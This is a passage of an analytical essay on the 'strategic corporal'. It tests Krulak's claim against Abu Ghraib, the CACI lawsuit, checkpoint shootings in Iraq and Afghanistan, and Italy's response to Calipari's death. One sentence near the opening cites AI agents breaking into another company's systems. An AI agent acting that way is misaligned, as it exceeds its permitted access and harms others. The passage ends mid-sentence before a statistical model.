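# The strategic corporal: when low-level actions have strategic consequences

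## Krulak's claim and how to test it

A strategic corporal is a junior military leader whose decisions on the spot affect the outcome of the larger operation. General Charles Krulak, commandant of the US Marine Corps from 1995 to 1999, named the idea in the January 1999 issue of Leatherneck, a Marine magazine. *The strategic corporal* (Krulak, 1999) argued that the success of a whole mission could depend on what one corporal, in charge of perhaps a dozen Marines, did in a few minutes at a street corner. Soldiers and scholars in other countries, including Britain and Australia, have since taken up the phrase. The question of whether one low-level action can affect a larger operation now also arises outside war, when a driverless car injures a pedestrian or when AI agents (AI systems that use software tools to complete tasks over many steps) break into another company's systems.

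### The levels of war

Military writers divide war into three levels. The tactical level is the fighting of single engagements, the strategic level is the political and military aims that the fighting serves, and the operational level is the campaign that links the two. The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1-2* (1997), a manual on campaigning with a foreword by Krulak, illustrates all three with a battle of the American Revolution. In March 1781 General Nathanael Greene fought the British under Lord Cornwallis at Guilford Courthouse in North Carolina and had to leave the field, so he lost tactically. But the British were short of supplies and worn out from chasing him for almost two months. They withdrew to the coast and left their scattered garrisons in South Carolina open to attack, which turned the campaign Greene's way. This helped the Americans at the strategic level, where the issue was whether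 Britain would keep its colonies.

This manual already outlines Krulak's later claim. The U.S. Marine Corps wrote that in the Second World War it usually took whole armies or fleets to produce a strategic effect, whereas in Somalia in the 1990s squads or even individuals could do so. News media with a global reach could give a minor tactical act political importance. Yet in the same chapter, strategy mostly shapes the results of tactics, and bad strategy is much more likely to waste good tactics than good tactics are to rescue bad strategy. By this account, Germany had better tactics than its enemies in both world wars but lost because of its strategy. Even a single battle can rarely decide a campaign, let alone a war, and a corporal's choice at a roadblock is probably even less likely to do so.

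### Corporal Hernandez

In a 1997 speech to the National Press Club in Washington, Krulak predicted that American troops would soon feed refugees, hold two warring tribes apart and fight a lethal battle on the same day, "all within three city blocks". He called this the three-block war. *Fatally flawed* (Dorn and Varey, 2008) traces the idea to the Marines' experiences in Somalia and the former Yugoslavia.

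The essay illustrates the image with a fictional story about Corporal Hernandez, a squad leader guarding a food distribution point that serves over 5,000 people a day in Tugala, the invented capital of a central African country in famine and civil war. Soon after 6.30, a supply convoy brings news that the men of a warlord named Nedeed are gathering by the river. Hernandez takes his squad four hundred metres north to man a roadblock. By 9.15 the crowd there is large and includes more young men than usual, and Nedeed's chief rival, Mubasa, is heading for the same crossroads. Hernandez closes the road, and the crowd presses forward. At 9.31 a relief helicopter crashes several blocks away, apparently after fire from the ground. At least two people crawl out alive, and Nedeed's men rush across the bridge towards them. Four minutes later, three vehicles full of Mubasa's gunmen push through to the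 barricade, followed by a film crew. A rock cuts open a Marine's face, a petrol bomb lands in the position, and another corporal, on a rooftop, asks permission to go and help the helicopter's crew.

Hernandez arguably has permission to shoot, because his rules of engagement treat anyone with an automatic weapon as hostile and Mubasa's men are waving theirs. He holds back because gunfire would probably kill civilians and endanger the aid mission. He also knows that his lieutenant is minutes away with another squad. The helicopter, he knows, has come down in the sector of a multinational force that has checkpoints on Nedeed's route to the crash site. That force has sent medics but does not know that Nedeed is coming, so Hernandez leaves his lookout on the roof and radios the Marine liaison with the force, which reinforces its checkpoints. The lieutenant arrives with a respected local mediator,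 who addresses the crowd through a bullhorn. Mubasa's men back away, and the danger passes within minutes.

Krulak concluded from the story that junior leaders would have to make decisions of this kind, because small units now worked far from senior officers. He expected cameras to be present, and Marines to answer to the "court of public opinion" as well as to their superiors. Onlookers would see the individual Marine as representing his country, often as "the most conspicuous symbol of American foreign policy". This is attribution, which means treating one member's act as the act of the army, state or company behind it. Much of Krulak's argument depends on attribution, since governments seldom change policy because of what one stranger did on his own account.

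Krulak's claim gets stronger within a page. He first writes that the outcome of an operation "may hinge" on small-unit leaders, then that the Marine "will potentially influence" the strategic level, and finally that the Marine's actions "will directly impact" the outcome. Readers can't tell from the story which version is right, because Krulak invented all of it, including the disaster that Hernandez averts.

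Krulak meant his corporal to succeed. Hernandez stays calm because the Corps has trained him and trusts him, and the essay calls for more training and more trust. Franklin Annis, a National Guard officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, complains that later readers turned an encouraging figure into a warning about blunders. Krulak did know that low-level actions could also do strategic harm. In September 1995, a couple of months after he became commandant, two Marines and a sailor raped a girl on the Japanese island of Okinawa. In Defense One's *Want to Understand the Future of War?* (2018), Krulak said that the crime had "massive strategic importance" and that "we've never gotten over it".

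Successes like Hernandez's leave little evidence to study. The film crew would have recorded the shooting if he had opened fire, but he did not, and the crowd calmed down. Real corporals who choose well seldom cause an inquiry or a change of policy, so most known cases are failures, and counting them cannot show how often junior leaders help a strategy succeed.

After Krulak retired, the strategic corporal lasted better than the three-block war. US forces never wrote the three-block war into doctrine, as Dorn and Varey point out, but Canada's army adopted it in 2004–05, under General Rick Hillier, as a guide to how the whole force should train and fight. Dorn and Varey object that a description of one kind of street had become a strategy for entire missions. They also object that nobody had settled what the blocks contained, since Krulak's "mid-intensity" battle became a "high-intensity"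 one in some Canadian versions. In a joint manual on urban operations published in December 2017 and quoted by Defense One, the US Army and Marine Corps dropped Krulak's "may" and wrote that under media scrutiny "the action of one Soldier/Marine has significant strategic implications".

### Three claims under one name

People now use the phrase for at least three different claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

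The boldest version of the claim is that one act decides a war. Krulak did not write this, and the Marine Corps' remark about single battles counts against it.

A more modest claim is that one act changes a strategic decision, such as whether a president brings troops home, an ally closes a base or a regulator suspends a licence. The war may continue, and the side whose soldier erred may still win. This claim is the closest to Krulak's text, since he wrote about the outcome of an operation. It is also the easiest to check, because a decision has a date and an author, and records often give the reasons for it.

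Many small acts may also change the outcome together, even if no single one would. The claim matters most in counterinsurgency, which is war against an armed movement living among a population whose cooperation both sides need. The U.S. Marine Corps manual describes a government that wants to isolate insurgents from the population. Its troops win their fights but kill many bystanders and wreck much property, and the insurgents' cause becomes more appealing to the people. Preventing any one of those deaths would not change the result. Evidence for this has to be statistical, such as data on whether attacks rise in districts where soldiers have killed civilians. The remedy depends more on whoever wrote the rules for all the corporals than on any one corporal.

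The word "strategic" needs a fixed meaning too, or every scandal will qualify. A strategic outcome is a change in war aims, force levels, alliances, legal permission to operate, or who wins. For a company, it is a change in whether or how it may operate. Bad headlines, an apology or a court martial do not count by themselves.

### From the act to the outcome

To have strategic consequences, an act in one street must somehow affect the people who decide about wars. One way is by exposing a policy. Photographs or a leaked report show outsiders what soldiers did, and the outsiders ask who allowed it and trace the act up the chain of command to an order or a rule. They are then right to attribute the act to the army, because the army ordered or allowed it.

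An act can also turn local people hostile. Relatives and neighbours of the dead may stop passing on information, shelter the other side or join it. This can happen even if nobody films the act, because local people were there or heard about it from someone who was. Lovell and Baker (2017) note in *The Strategic Corporal Revisited* that a junior soldier's decisions carry particular weight where success depends on local people's perceptions.

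Sometimes an opponent wrongly concludes that a government intended a low-level act. If a patrol strays over a border or a crew fires without orders, the other side can see what happened but not what the orders were, and it may respond as if the government had ordered the act. Lovell and Baker raise the case of tactical nuclear weapons held by units with wide freedom of action, where an accident or a poor decision could widen a conflict by mistake. They admit that this is far from what Krulak had in mind.

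The remaining route is through consent. An army abroad depends on the consent of its host, its allies and its own public, and a company depends on that of its regulator. Any of them can withdraw consent or attach conditions to it. In Okinawa, a crime that involved no enemy and no military decision set off a protest movement that was still going in 2018, according to Defense One. The United States has kept bases on the island, though it has agreed to give up the Marine air station at Futenma, so the case is better evidence that consent can weaken than that it can be lost.

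### Four questions

Whether a given case supports Krulak depends on the answers to four questions:

- Who acted, and on whose orders?
- By what route did the act reach the strategic level?
- What changed there?
- What would probably have happened anyway?

The question about orders matters because a soldier who carries out a policy is not a strategic corporal in Krulak's sense. Somalia, the most prominent real operation in his essay, is therefore a doubtful example. President Clinton announced the American withdrawal days after the battle of Mogadishu in October 1993, but a general had ordered the raid that began the battle. Even Hernandez works within decisions made by others. His commander had met each warlord early on and explained how the Marines would treat armed men, and the factions had kept quiet in the American sector since. *Joint Task Force Commanders and the "Three Block War"*,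 a 1999–2000 monograph by the Marine major Phillip Boggs, similarly gives the commander of the whole force a critical part in setting the conditions for success on the street.

The last of the four questions requires a counterfactual estimate of what would have happened without the low-level act. Suppose Hernandez had opened fire, the film crew had recorded dead civilians, and Washington had ended the mission a week later. If the mission had been going well, with firm support at home, the shooting was a cause, because the troops would probably have stayed without it. If the president had already been looking for a way out, it was a trigger, which set the date of a withdrawal that was coming anyway. If the outcry was about the rules themselves, under which Marines treated anyone with an automatic weapon as hostile in a city full of such weapons, the shooting was a revelation, because it exposed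 the policy that caused the damage.

An incident fully supports Krulak's claim only if it caused the strategic change. An incident that triggered the change can still matter a good deal, since a withdrawal that comes two years early differs from one that comes on schedule. If the incident was a revelation, attention shifts from the corporal to the people who wrote the rules. Real cases often mix these roles, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the incident, so the judgement has to rest on indirect evidence. The best evidence is papers written before the incident, because they show what leaders were already planning. Leaders' later statements are weaker evidence, because an incident gives them a convenient reason for a step they wanted to take anyway.

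Some operations leave little for a corporal to decide. In a chapter of Lovell and Baker's book, Samuel Chan describes the 492 Singaporean service members who served in the war in Afghanistan between 2007 and 2013. Singapore sent them largely for the sake of its relations with Washington, picked narrow specialist tasks for them, and got what it wanted without relying on the initiative of its junior ranks. Discussions of the strategic corporal seldom include cases like this, or acts that became known worldwide but changed nothing. A test that draws only on famous scandals with large consequences will make low-level acts look more powerful than they are.

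## Abu Ghraib

Abu Ghraib, a prison outside Baghdad, is the best-known case in which the misconduct of low-ranking soldiers supposedly had strategic consequences. American military police abused Iraqi detainees there in late 2003 and photographed themselves doing it. One of the main offenders, Charles Graner, was a corporal. The photographs led to inquiries that reached the secretary of defense, Donald Rumsfeld. There is good evidence that the photographs changed the rules for interrogating prisoners, but much less evidence that they changed the course of the war.

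### From the cellblock to the broadcast

Abu Ghraib held ordinary Iraqi criminals and people suspected of attacking US forces. Soldiers of the 372nd Military Police Company guarded Tier 1A, the wing for detainees whom military intelligence wanted to question. On 7 November 2003 prisoners rioted over food distribution, and guards moved seven suspected instigators to Tier 1A. According to Feltey's *Debunking the Myth of the Strategic Corporal* (2015), a US Army officer's master's thesis, a guard named Graner wanted to teach the seven not to riot. He and several other guards stripped the men, beat them, forced them into sexual positions and posed for pictures beside them.

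General Antonio Taguba's *Article 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade* found numerous other incidents of abuse between October and December 2003. Guards kept detainees naked for days and frightened them with dogs, one of which bit a man severely. They also stood a hooded man on a box and attached wires to him to simulate electric torture.

In early January 2004 Specialist Joseph Darby, a soldier in the same company, gave army criminal investigators a compact disc of the photographs. By 17 January the army had suspended the commanders of the company and its battalion. Two days later Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the senior American commander in Iraq, asked for a general to investigate the whole brigade. The army appointed Taguba on 31 January. He and his team reviewed about fifty witness statements, several confessions and the photographs, and he submitted his report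 on 9 March. The army therefore knew most of what had happened seven weeks before the public did. Someone leaked the photographs, and CBS showed them on *60 Minutes II* on 28 April.

By then, commanders had been receiving written reports of trouble for almost a year. In May 2003 soldiers at Camp Bucca, another American prison in Iraq, reported that four military policemen had kicked and beaten newly arrived detainees. The four belonged to the battalion that later guarded Abu Ghraib. The army charged them, but Taguba found no evidence that the brigade's commander, Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, had then reminded her soldiers of the Geneva Conventions. In the autumn Major General Donald Ryder, the army's provost marshal general, inspected the prisons in Iraq. He criticised the training and the mixing of different kinds of prisoner, but concluded that no military police unit was mistreating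 people on purpose. Taguba noted that many of the abuses at Abu Ghraib took place during or around the time of Ryder's inspection.

Few people could read these reports, and those who did had to rely on a witness's word or an inspector's judgement. The photographs were much harder to doubt. The guards had taken them, so nobody could plausibly dismiss them as enemy propaganda, and viewers needed no English or knowledge of the army to understand them. They also showed that American soldiers were responsible, which made it easy to blame the United States. Taguba's secret report omitted the images that later shocked the public, because they were so sensitive and because prosecutors might need them.

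Investigators needed witnesses and documents to find out whether anyone had told a guard to strip a prisoner, because a photograph of the guard beside the naked prisoner could not show this.

### A few guards, or a policy from Washington

Bush administration officials at first blamed the guards. Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, attributed the abuse to "a few bad apples". Carl Levin, the Democratic senator who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee when it investigated the matter, called that account "simply false" in *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (Levin, 2009). The official inquiries reached conclusions between these two views, and the later ones found more responsibility higher up.

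Taguba's orders covered one brigade of military police, so he looked mostly at guards and their officers, but he found that military intelligence and other government interrogators had asked guards to "set the conditions" for questioning. Sergeant Javal Davis said intelligence staff had told guards to loosen a prisoner up or make sure he had a bad night, and had praised Graner for the results. Specialist Sabrina Harman said her job was to keep detainees awake. Davis and Harman were suspects and had good reason to shift the blame. But Neil Wallin, a medic who was not a suspect, also saw guards make new prisoners wear women's underwear, which he took as a way to break them down. Taguba found no direct evidence that the guards had taken part in the interrogations themselves.

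He also blamed the guards' commanders. The company and its battalion had received no training in running a prison before they went to Iraq, and few soldiers or detainees saw a copy of the Geneva Conventions. The Army Inspector General's *Alleged Improprieties by BG Janis Karpinski* later upheld a finding of dereliction of duty against Karpinski, but not the allegations that she had disobeyed an order and misled investigators.

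In May 2004, soon after the broadcast, Rumsfeld appointed a four-member panel led by James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense. By August the panel had concluded that abuse was widespread, but that senior officials had no policy of abuse and no approved procedure allowed what the guards had done, according to Government Executive's *Panel* (2004). It still found "institutional and personal responsibility at higher levels". According to Ricks's *Report Puts a Dent in Rumsfeld's Reputation* (2004), the panel also criticised the Iraq war plan that Rumsfeld had helped to shape and his slow response to the insurgency in the summer of 2003. These are criticisms of neglect and bad planning, and Feltey overstates them when he writes that the report in effect revealed official approval of torture.

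The most detailed account of the policy is the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, which members of both parties endorsed in November 2008. The committee traced the techniques to SERE (survival, evasion, resistance and escape) training courses, in which instructors strip and hood American troops, disrupt their sleep and put them in painful positions so that they can withstand captors who ignore the Geneva Conventions. In October 2002 the American commander at Guantanamo Bay asked for permission to use similar methods on detainees. The army, navy, air force and Marines all raised legal concerns. On 2 December Rumsfeld signed a memo approving fifteen of the eighteen techniques requested, including nudity, stress positions and the use of dogs to frighten people.

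Rumsfeld withdrew this approval on 15 January 2003, after the navy's chief lawyer, Alberto Mora, threatened to put his objections on record. By then interrogators in Afghanistan had the list. A special operations unit brought an Afghan version to Iraq. In the summer of 2003 Captain Carolyn Wood, who had seen the approved list in Afghanistan, was running interrogations at Abu Ghraib. She sent her superiors the special operations unit's policy, almost unchanged, as a proposal for use there. Around the same time Sanchez's headquarters sent an email asking for a "wish list" of techniques and saying that "the gloves are coming off".

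On 14 September Sanchez authorised stress positions, dogs and sleep control in interrogations throughout Iraq. After his superiors' lawyers objected, he dropped many of the harsher methods on 12 October, but the new policy was unclear about dogs. So the abuse that Taguba described took place just after harsh methods had been official policy for a month, and under rules that interrogators found confusing.

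Sanchez's policy did not include forced nudity. Major General George Fay, who investigated the intelligence side of Abu Ghraib in 2004 with Lieutenant General Anthony Jones, concluded that interrogators had brought the practice from Guantanamo by way of Afghanistan. He thought it had contributed to a climate in which depravity seemed acceptable, and that Rumsfeld's December 2002 approval had contributed to the harsh interrogations at Abu Ghraib a year later. The Senate committee went further and called the interrogation policies "a major cause" of detainee abuse.

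Policy explains some of what happened well. Guards deprived prisoners of sleep and clothes and threatened them with dogs, and officials had approved each method somewhere at some time. The same techniques had appeared at Guantanamo and in Afghanistan, where Graner and his colleagues had no influence.

It explains the beatings, the piles of naked men and the sexual posing much less well. No inquiry found an order for these. According to Feltey, the seven men were abused on 7 November because they had rioted, and he does not connect that night with any interrogation. At Camp Bucca, soldiers from the same battalion had beaten prisoners months before Sanchez issued any interrogation policy. When intelligence staff told one guard, Specialist Jason Kennel, to take away detainees' mattresses, sheets and clothes, he said they would have to give him paperwork. He later learned that guards were not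 allowed to embarrass prisoners. Kennel's caution and Darby's decision to report the abuse show that a junior soldier at Abu Ghraib could recognise that something was wrong.

The fairest reading is that Washington's policy made some of the abuse seem normal, poor supervision let it continue, and some guards added their own cruelties. Feltey's verdict that the guards were "merely carrying out" a policy excuses them too much, but Wolfowitz's version leaves out the interrogators' requests and the approvals behind them. Because many of their acts followed the lead of officials, the guards only partly fit Krulak's idea of a strategic corporal.

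### What changed in Iraq

Iraqi opinion should be the best place to look for an effect on the war, since pollsters surveyed Iraqis both before and after the broadcast. The Middle East historian Juan Cole (2004) reported in *Poll* that the share of Iraqis who saw American troops as occupiers rose from 20 percent in an October 2003 survey to 47 percent in January 2004 and almost 90 percent in a poll that spring. An Iraqi research centre surveyed 1,600 people in all the main regions for the spring poll, according to the news article *Iraqi poll to be released next week shows surge in popularity*. It interviewed them before the scandal, so the photographs cannot explain the rise.

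The first large poll after the broadcast ran in six cities from 14 to 23 May. The Coalition Provisional Authority, the American-led body then governing Iraq, commissioned it. The Independent reported that 92 percent of respondents called the coalition's troops occupiers and 2 percent called them liberators. A rise from almost 90 percent to 92 percent between two polls with different samples is not evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule one out. The figure had little room left to rise, and people who already saw the Americans as occupiers could still come to hate them more. Newsweek's *Grim Numbers* said the photographs had "accelerated a long-term decline" in support for the occupation. The decline is clear enough, but these figures do not show that it accelerated.

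The May poll is more useful as evidence that people can take the acts of a few soldiers as typical of a whole nation. Newsweek reported that 54 percent of respondents agreed that all Americans behave like the guards and that 61 percent expected nobody to be punished. This evidence is unusually direct but limited, because nobody had asked the question before the broadcast and agreeing with a pollster's statement need not change what a person does. But 71 percent also said that the revelations had surprised them, which suggests that many Iraqis learned something new from the photographs.

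Moqtada al-Sadr, the Shia cleric who launched an uprising against the occupation that April, also gained support. In the May poll, 81 percent said their opinion of him had improved. But in the earlier poll, before the photographs, 68 percent already supported him at least somewhat. Even in May he would have finished far behind in a presidential election, according to the Taipei Times (2004). His popularity probably owed more to the uprising than to Abu Ghraib.

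Many people believe the photographs helped insurgents find recruits. In June 2008, after leaving the navy, Mora told the Senate committee that some serving admirals and generals considered Abu Ghraib and Guantanamo the first and second identifiable causes of American combat deaths in Iraq, because these symbols drew so many fighters into the insurgency. If they were right, the actions of a few guards led to many American deaths. But Mora was passing on the opinions of officers he did not name, and he gave no figures for recruits or attacks. He was also not a neutral witness, since he had opposed the harsh techniques from the start.

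Even if the officers were right, half of the effect would come from the president's own policies, which created the prison at Guantanamo, and not from low-ranking soldiers. The claim is plausible, because humiliation is a common reason to take up arms and the pictures were easy to use as propaganda. But it is much weaker evidence than the statistical work on whether attacks rise after soldiers kill civilians.

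The evidence on allies is weaker still. In *Statement of Senator Carl Levin on Senate Armed Services Committee Report*, Levin (2008) claimed that the abuse of detainees had damaged America's ability to attract allies. The committee made the same claim, citing a 2007 BBC poll in which 29 percent of people around the world thought the United States was a mainly positive influence. By then the war was four years old and unpopular in many countries for other reasons. In its summary, the committee names no government that withdrew its troops or stopped handing over prisoners because of the photographs. Allied officials may well have become more careful about detention, but America's bad reputation is not in itself a change in its alliances.

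### What changed in the United States

Polls cannot show how much the photographs reduced Americans' support for the war, because calls for withdrawal peaked in the spring of 2004 after both the revelations and a sharp increase in fighting. According to Pew Research Center figures, the share of Americans who wanted their troops to leave fell to 36 percent by October, then climbed to 46 percent in 2005, about as high as it had been in the spring of 2004. The later rise began months after the photographs were broadcast, while the war went on.

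The effect on interrogation is easier to document. The photographs led to two long Senate investigations, according to the Levin Center's *Congress Investigates the Torture and Mistreatment of War Detainees* (2024). In December 2005 Congress passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in American custody and limited military interrogators to the methods in the army's manual. The act was a strategic outcome because it changed the army's legal permission to operate, although it affected how the army could question prisoners, not whether it could fight. The photographs were probably an important cause of the law, but Congress had also learned of abuse at Guantanamo and in Afghanistan by the time it voted.

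Part of the legal retreat began before Darby handed over his disc of photographs in January 2004. In late December 2003, Jack Goldsmith, a senior Justice Department lawyer, told the Pentagon to stop relying on a memo that exempted some military interrogations from the law against torture.

Goldsmith's decision had little immediate effect on the people who knew the techniques best. In 2004 the agency that oversees SERE training was still planning to send a team to Afghanistan to help question detainees, and the Senate committee could not tell whether the agency knew that the legal advice had changed. The military cancelled the trip after the scandal broke. In September 2004 the agency's parent command ruled that helping with interrogations was outside its duties. The cancelled trip was minor compared with the war in Iraq, but it is the clearest link between the photographs and a decision,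 because the committee could identify the plan, the scandal and the cancellation that followed.

Some people also suspected that the scandal influenced the Supreme Court. In June 2004 the court decided two cases about Guantanamo and a third, *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain*, which left foreigners some room to sue in American courts over serious human rights abuses. The legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union found it "hard to believe" that Abu Ghraib had not affected the judges, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). He may have been right, but he was guessing at the judges' private thinking.

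### Without the photographs

The occupation was already in serious trouble when CBS showed the photographs. Marines had been fighting insurgents in Fallujah for most of April, while Sadr's militia was fighting the coalition in Baghdad and the south. The siege of a Sunni city and a Shia uprising would have turned many Iraqis against the Americans even without Abu Ghraib. The May poll came after all three events, so their effects on its results cannot be separated. The earlier poll suggests that hostility would have been very high anyway.

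There is also no sign that the abuse changed American war aims or force levels. The United States handed formal authority to an Iraqi government in June 2004, as it had planned since the previous November. It sent more troops in 2007 and withdrew in 2011. The abuse may have led to American deaths by helping the insurgency, as Mora's officers believed, and nobody can rule that out with the available figures.

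The guards would probably have gone to trial even without the broadcast, since criminal investigators had the disc in January and several suspects had confessed. But there would have been far less pressure to look beyond the brigade. Taguba had examined only the military police, and his report was secret. Rumsfeld appointed Schlesinger's panel only after the pictures were public, and the Senate began its own inquiries because of them. The policy might still have come out later, because many officials knew about it and several military lawyers had objected to it in writing. Any delay would have mattered to the detainees, since the team for Afghanistan was still preparing to leave.

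Abu Ghraib mattered mainly because of what it revealed. Pictures of the guards' acts made people ask who had approved such treatment, and some of the answers led to Rumsfeld's office. The acts alone did not change American strategy. A low-level act can thus matter a great deal even when the person who commits it decides very little. Stricter control of corporals would have dealt with only part of the problem, because some of the pressure on the guards came from above.

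Darby arguably fits Krulak's description better than Graner does. Darby was a junior soldier who made a difficult decision without orders, and its consequences reached Washington. However, he went to army investigators rather than the press, and the photographs became public only after someone else leaked them.

### The case against CACI

Some of the interrogators at Abu Ghraib were civilians from CACI, a Virginia company under contract to the US government. Fay and Jones found in 2004 that CACI employees had taken part in the abuse and encouraged it, according to Common Dreams' *'Correct This Injustice'*. The company denies wrongdoing.

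Three former detainees, Suhail Al Shimari, Salah Al-Ejaili and Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e, sued CACI in 2008 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over violations of international law. The case took sixteen years to reach trial, and in April 2024 the first jury failed to agree. A second jury found CACI liable that November and awarded the men $42 million in total (Fortune, 2024). The verdict was for conspiracy, so the jury did not need to find that CACI's own staff had carried out each act of abuse.

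A federal appeals court upheld the verdict two to one in March 2026, according to Just Security (2026). In June, the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 law, leaving room only for claims that correspond to three eighteenth-century offences, including piracy. The three Iraqis argued that CACI had behaved like a pirate because it had acted cruelly, for profit and without any state's authority. The appeals court had made the same comparison in March, but on 28 August it reversed its decision and ordered the case dismissed. The Transnational Litigation Blog called the result sad but unsurprising.

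The judges reversed the verdict over the question of who may sue under an old law, and did not reject the jury's findings about what CACI had done. Even if the verdict had stood, CACI would have had to pay damages but could have kept working for the government, so the suit would not have had a strategic effect on the company. On 30 November 2026 the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict.

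## Checkpoint shootings in Iraq and Afghanistan

American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan shot hundreds of civilians who came towards a checkpoint, patrol or convoy and did not stop in time. Unlike the guards at Abu Ghraib, who had hours to think about what they were doing, a soldier at a checkpoint had a few seconds and could not tell whether the car in front of him held a family or a bomb. Very few of these shootings became known outside the district where they happened, so a single shooting rarely had a chance to change a strategic decision. The shootings are a better test of the claim that many small acts can together change the outcome of a war.

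### The seconds before a shot

Soldiers learn to respond to an approaching stranger in graded steps, which armies call escalation of force. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) describes the steps as verbal and visual warnings, then non-lethal force, then lethal action.

Suppose a private is guarding a roadblock at dusk when he sees a car 100 metres away, travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. A car bomb can kill from a distance, so he wants the car to stop at least 30 metres from him. That gives him five seconds. He needs one or two seconds to see that the car is not slowing down. He shines a light or raises a hand, and waits to see whether the driver reacts. Then he fires a flare or a warning shot, and waits again. If the car is travelling at 80 kilometres an hour, he has about three seconds for all of this. The driver also has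 too little time, because a car at 80 kilometres an hour needs more than 50 metres to stop. Even a driver who obeys a signal at 70 metres will stop less than 30 metres from the soldier.

Many drivers did not understand the signals. A bright light in the dark hides the person holding it, some drivers cannot read a sign in English, and a raised hand or fist does not mean "stop" everywhere. In Iraq, kidnappers and militias also set up false checkpoints, which gave people a good reason not to stop for armed men they could not identify. The warning shot is the least reliable signal. A driver who hears gunfire may not know who is shooting or at whom, and speeding up to get away is a sensible reaction. A suicide bomber would speed up too, so a shot meant to help soldiers tell frightened drivers from attackers can make both react the same way.

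Even if nearly all drivers understood the warnings, a soldier who fired only at cars that ignored every one would still mostly shoot innocent people, because bombers are so rare. Suppose one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, and only one harmless driver in 1,000 misses the warnings. Of every 10,000 cars, about eleven will keep coming, and ten of those will be harmless. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

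At dusk on 18 January 2005, an American patrol in the northern Iraqi city of Tal Afar fired warning shots at a car and then fired into it. The soldiers killed the parents in the front seats and found their children in the back. The photographer Chris Hondros was with the patrol, and newspapers around the world printed his picture of a small girl screaming and spattered with blood. His pictures were as hard to doubt as those from Abu Ghraib, but they led to no comparable inquiry in Washington and no change in American strategy. Most viewers could see that the shooting was a terrible mistake, so they had less reason to ask who had ordered it.

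### What the armies counted

Nobody has a complete count of people killed this way. The fullest count for Iraq comes from American field reports that WikiLeaks published in October 2010. Journalists who reviewed them found that about 680 civilians and about 120 insurgents were killed in escalation-of-force incidents between 2004 and 2009. The units that did the shooting wrote these reports. The true number of civilians is probably higher, because some shootings went unreported and soldiers may have recorded some dead civilians as insurgents.

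Senior officers had begun to worry about the shootings by 2005. Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, who took over day-to-day command of the ground forces in Iraq in January 2006, thought that each unnecessary death made new enemies. He had the shootings reviewed and told units to investigate the serious ones rather than treat them as routine. The command told reporters in mid-2006 that these deaths had fallen from about one a day in 2005 to about one a week.

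If those figures are right, Chiarelli saved far more civilians than any single private could have by holding his fire. The soldiers at the checkpoints were no older or wiser in 2006 than in 2005, but their commanders paid more attention to what they did. Some of the decline may have had other causes. Iraqi drivers had learned to keep their distance from convoys, and soldiers may have reported fewer shootings once a report led to an investigation. Insurgent attacks also kept rising until the autumn of 2007, so other causes of violence outweighed whatever good the restraint did.

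The same problem arose later in Afghanistan. The New York Times reported in March 2010 that troops at checkpoints and in convoys had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer. General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander of the international force, had already tightened the rules on the use of force. He told his troops in a video conference that they had shot "an amazing number of people" and that, as far as he knew, none had proved to be a threat. Many of the cars, he added, had families in them. He said he was not criticising the soldiers, who had to make quick decisions in unclear situations.

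McChrystal's remark fits the arithmetic above, though it does not prove that the checkpoints were useless, since the guns may have deterred some bombers. When a force has shot well over a hundred people under a rule and found no attacker among them, the rule and the signals are mainly at fault, and better judgement by each soldier could correct only part of the problem.

### The death of Nicola Calipari

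One checkpoint shooting clearly did affect an allied government. On the evening of 4 March 2005 Nicola Calipari, a senior officer in Italy's military intelligence service, was travelling to Baghdad airport with Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whose release from kidnappers he had just secured. American soldiers had blocked a slip road on the route so that the US ambassador could travel safely, and had stayed there longer than planned. When the Italians' car came round the bend, a soldier shone a light at it and then opened fire with a machine gun. The bullets killed Calipari, who had leaned over Sgrena to protect her, and wounded Sgrena and the driver.

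The two governments investigated together and had access to witnesses, but they could not agree on what had happened and published separate reports. The Americans put the car's speed at about 80 kilometres an hour and found that the soldiers had followed their rules. The Italians thought the car had been going about half as fast. They pointed out that no signs marked the roadblock and blamed the soldiers' inexperience and stress, but did not accuse them of killing Calipari on purpose.

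Calipari became a national hero, and Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi, one of President Bush's closest allies, summoned the American ambassador. On 15 March Berlusconi said on television that Italy would begin to withdraw its roughly 3,000 troops from Iraq in September. This looks like the route through consent, and a smaller Italian contingent would count as a strategic outcome.

The evidence that the shooting caused the withdrawal is weak, though. Berlusconi soon described September as a hope rather than a fixed date, and most of the troops stayed through 2005. Early in 2006 his government said they would leave by the end of that year. Romano Prodi, who had promised to bring them home, won the election in April, and the last of them left in December. Most Italians had opposed the war from the start, and Spain had already pulled out. The shooting probably made it harder for Berlusconi to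 defend the mission and may have brought his announcement forward, but Italy would very likely have left in 2006 anyway.

The case also shows that the attention a shooting receives depends on who dies. Calipari was an official of an allied state and had just saved a hostage. The Iraqis who died at checkpoints that year had no government that could threaten to withdraw troops from the coalition, so their deaths could have a strategic effect only through their relatives and neighbours.

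### Iraq week by week

That effect is hard to measure because violent places have both more attacks and more civilian deaths. A simple comparison of districts would find a link even if no Iraqi had changed his behaviour because of a shooting. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) tried to get around this by using the role of chance in civilian deaths. Whether a stray bullet kills someone, for example, depends partly on whether a person happens to be standing at a window. In their data, the number of insurgent attacks in a district had a correlation of 0.95 with the number the week before. For civilians killed by the Coalition, the American-led force, the week-to-week correlation was only 0.04. The deaths in any one week were therefore close to random, so the researchers could study how attacks changed afterwards.

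They followed each of Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. The deaths came from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit group that collects press, hospital and morgue reports. The attacks, nearly 169,000 of them, came from the Coalition's own records. Their main model relates the change in attacks in one week to the change in civilian deaths the week before:

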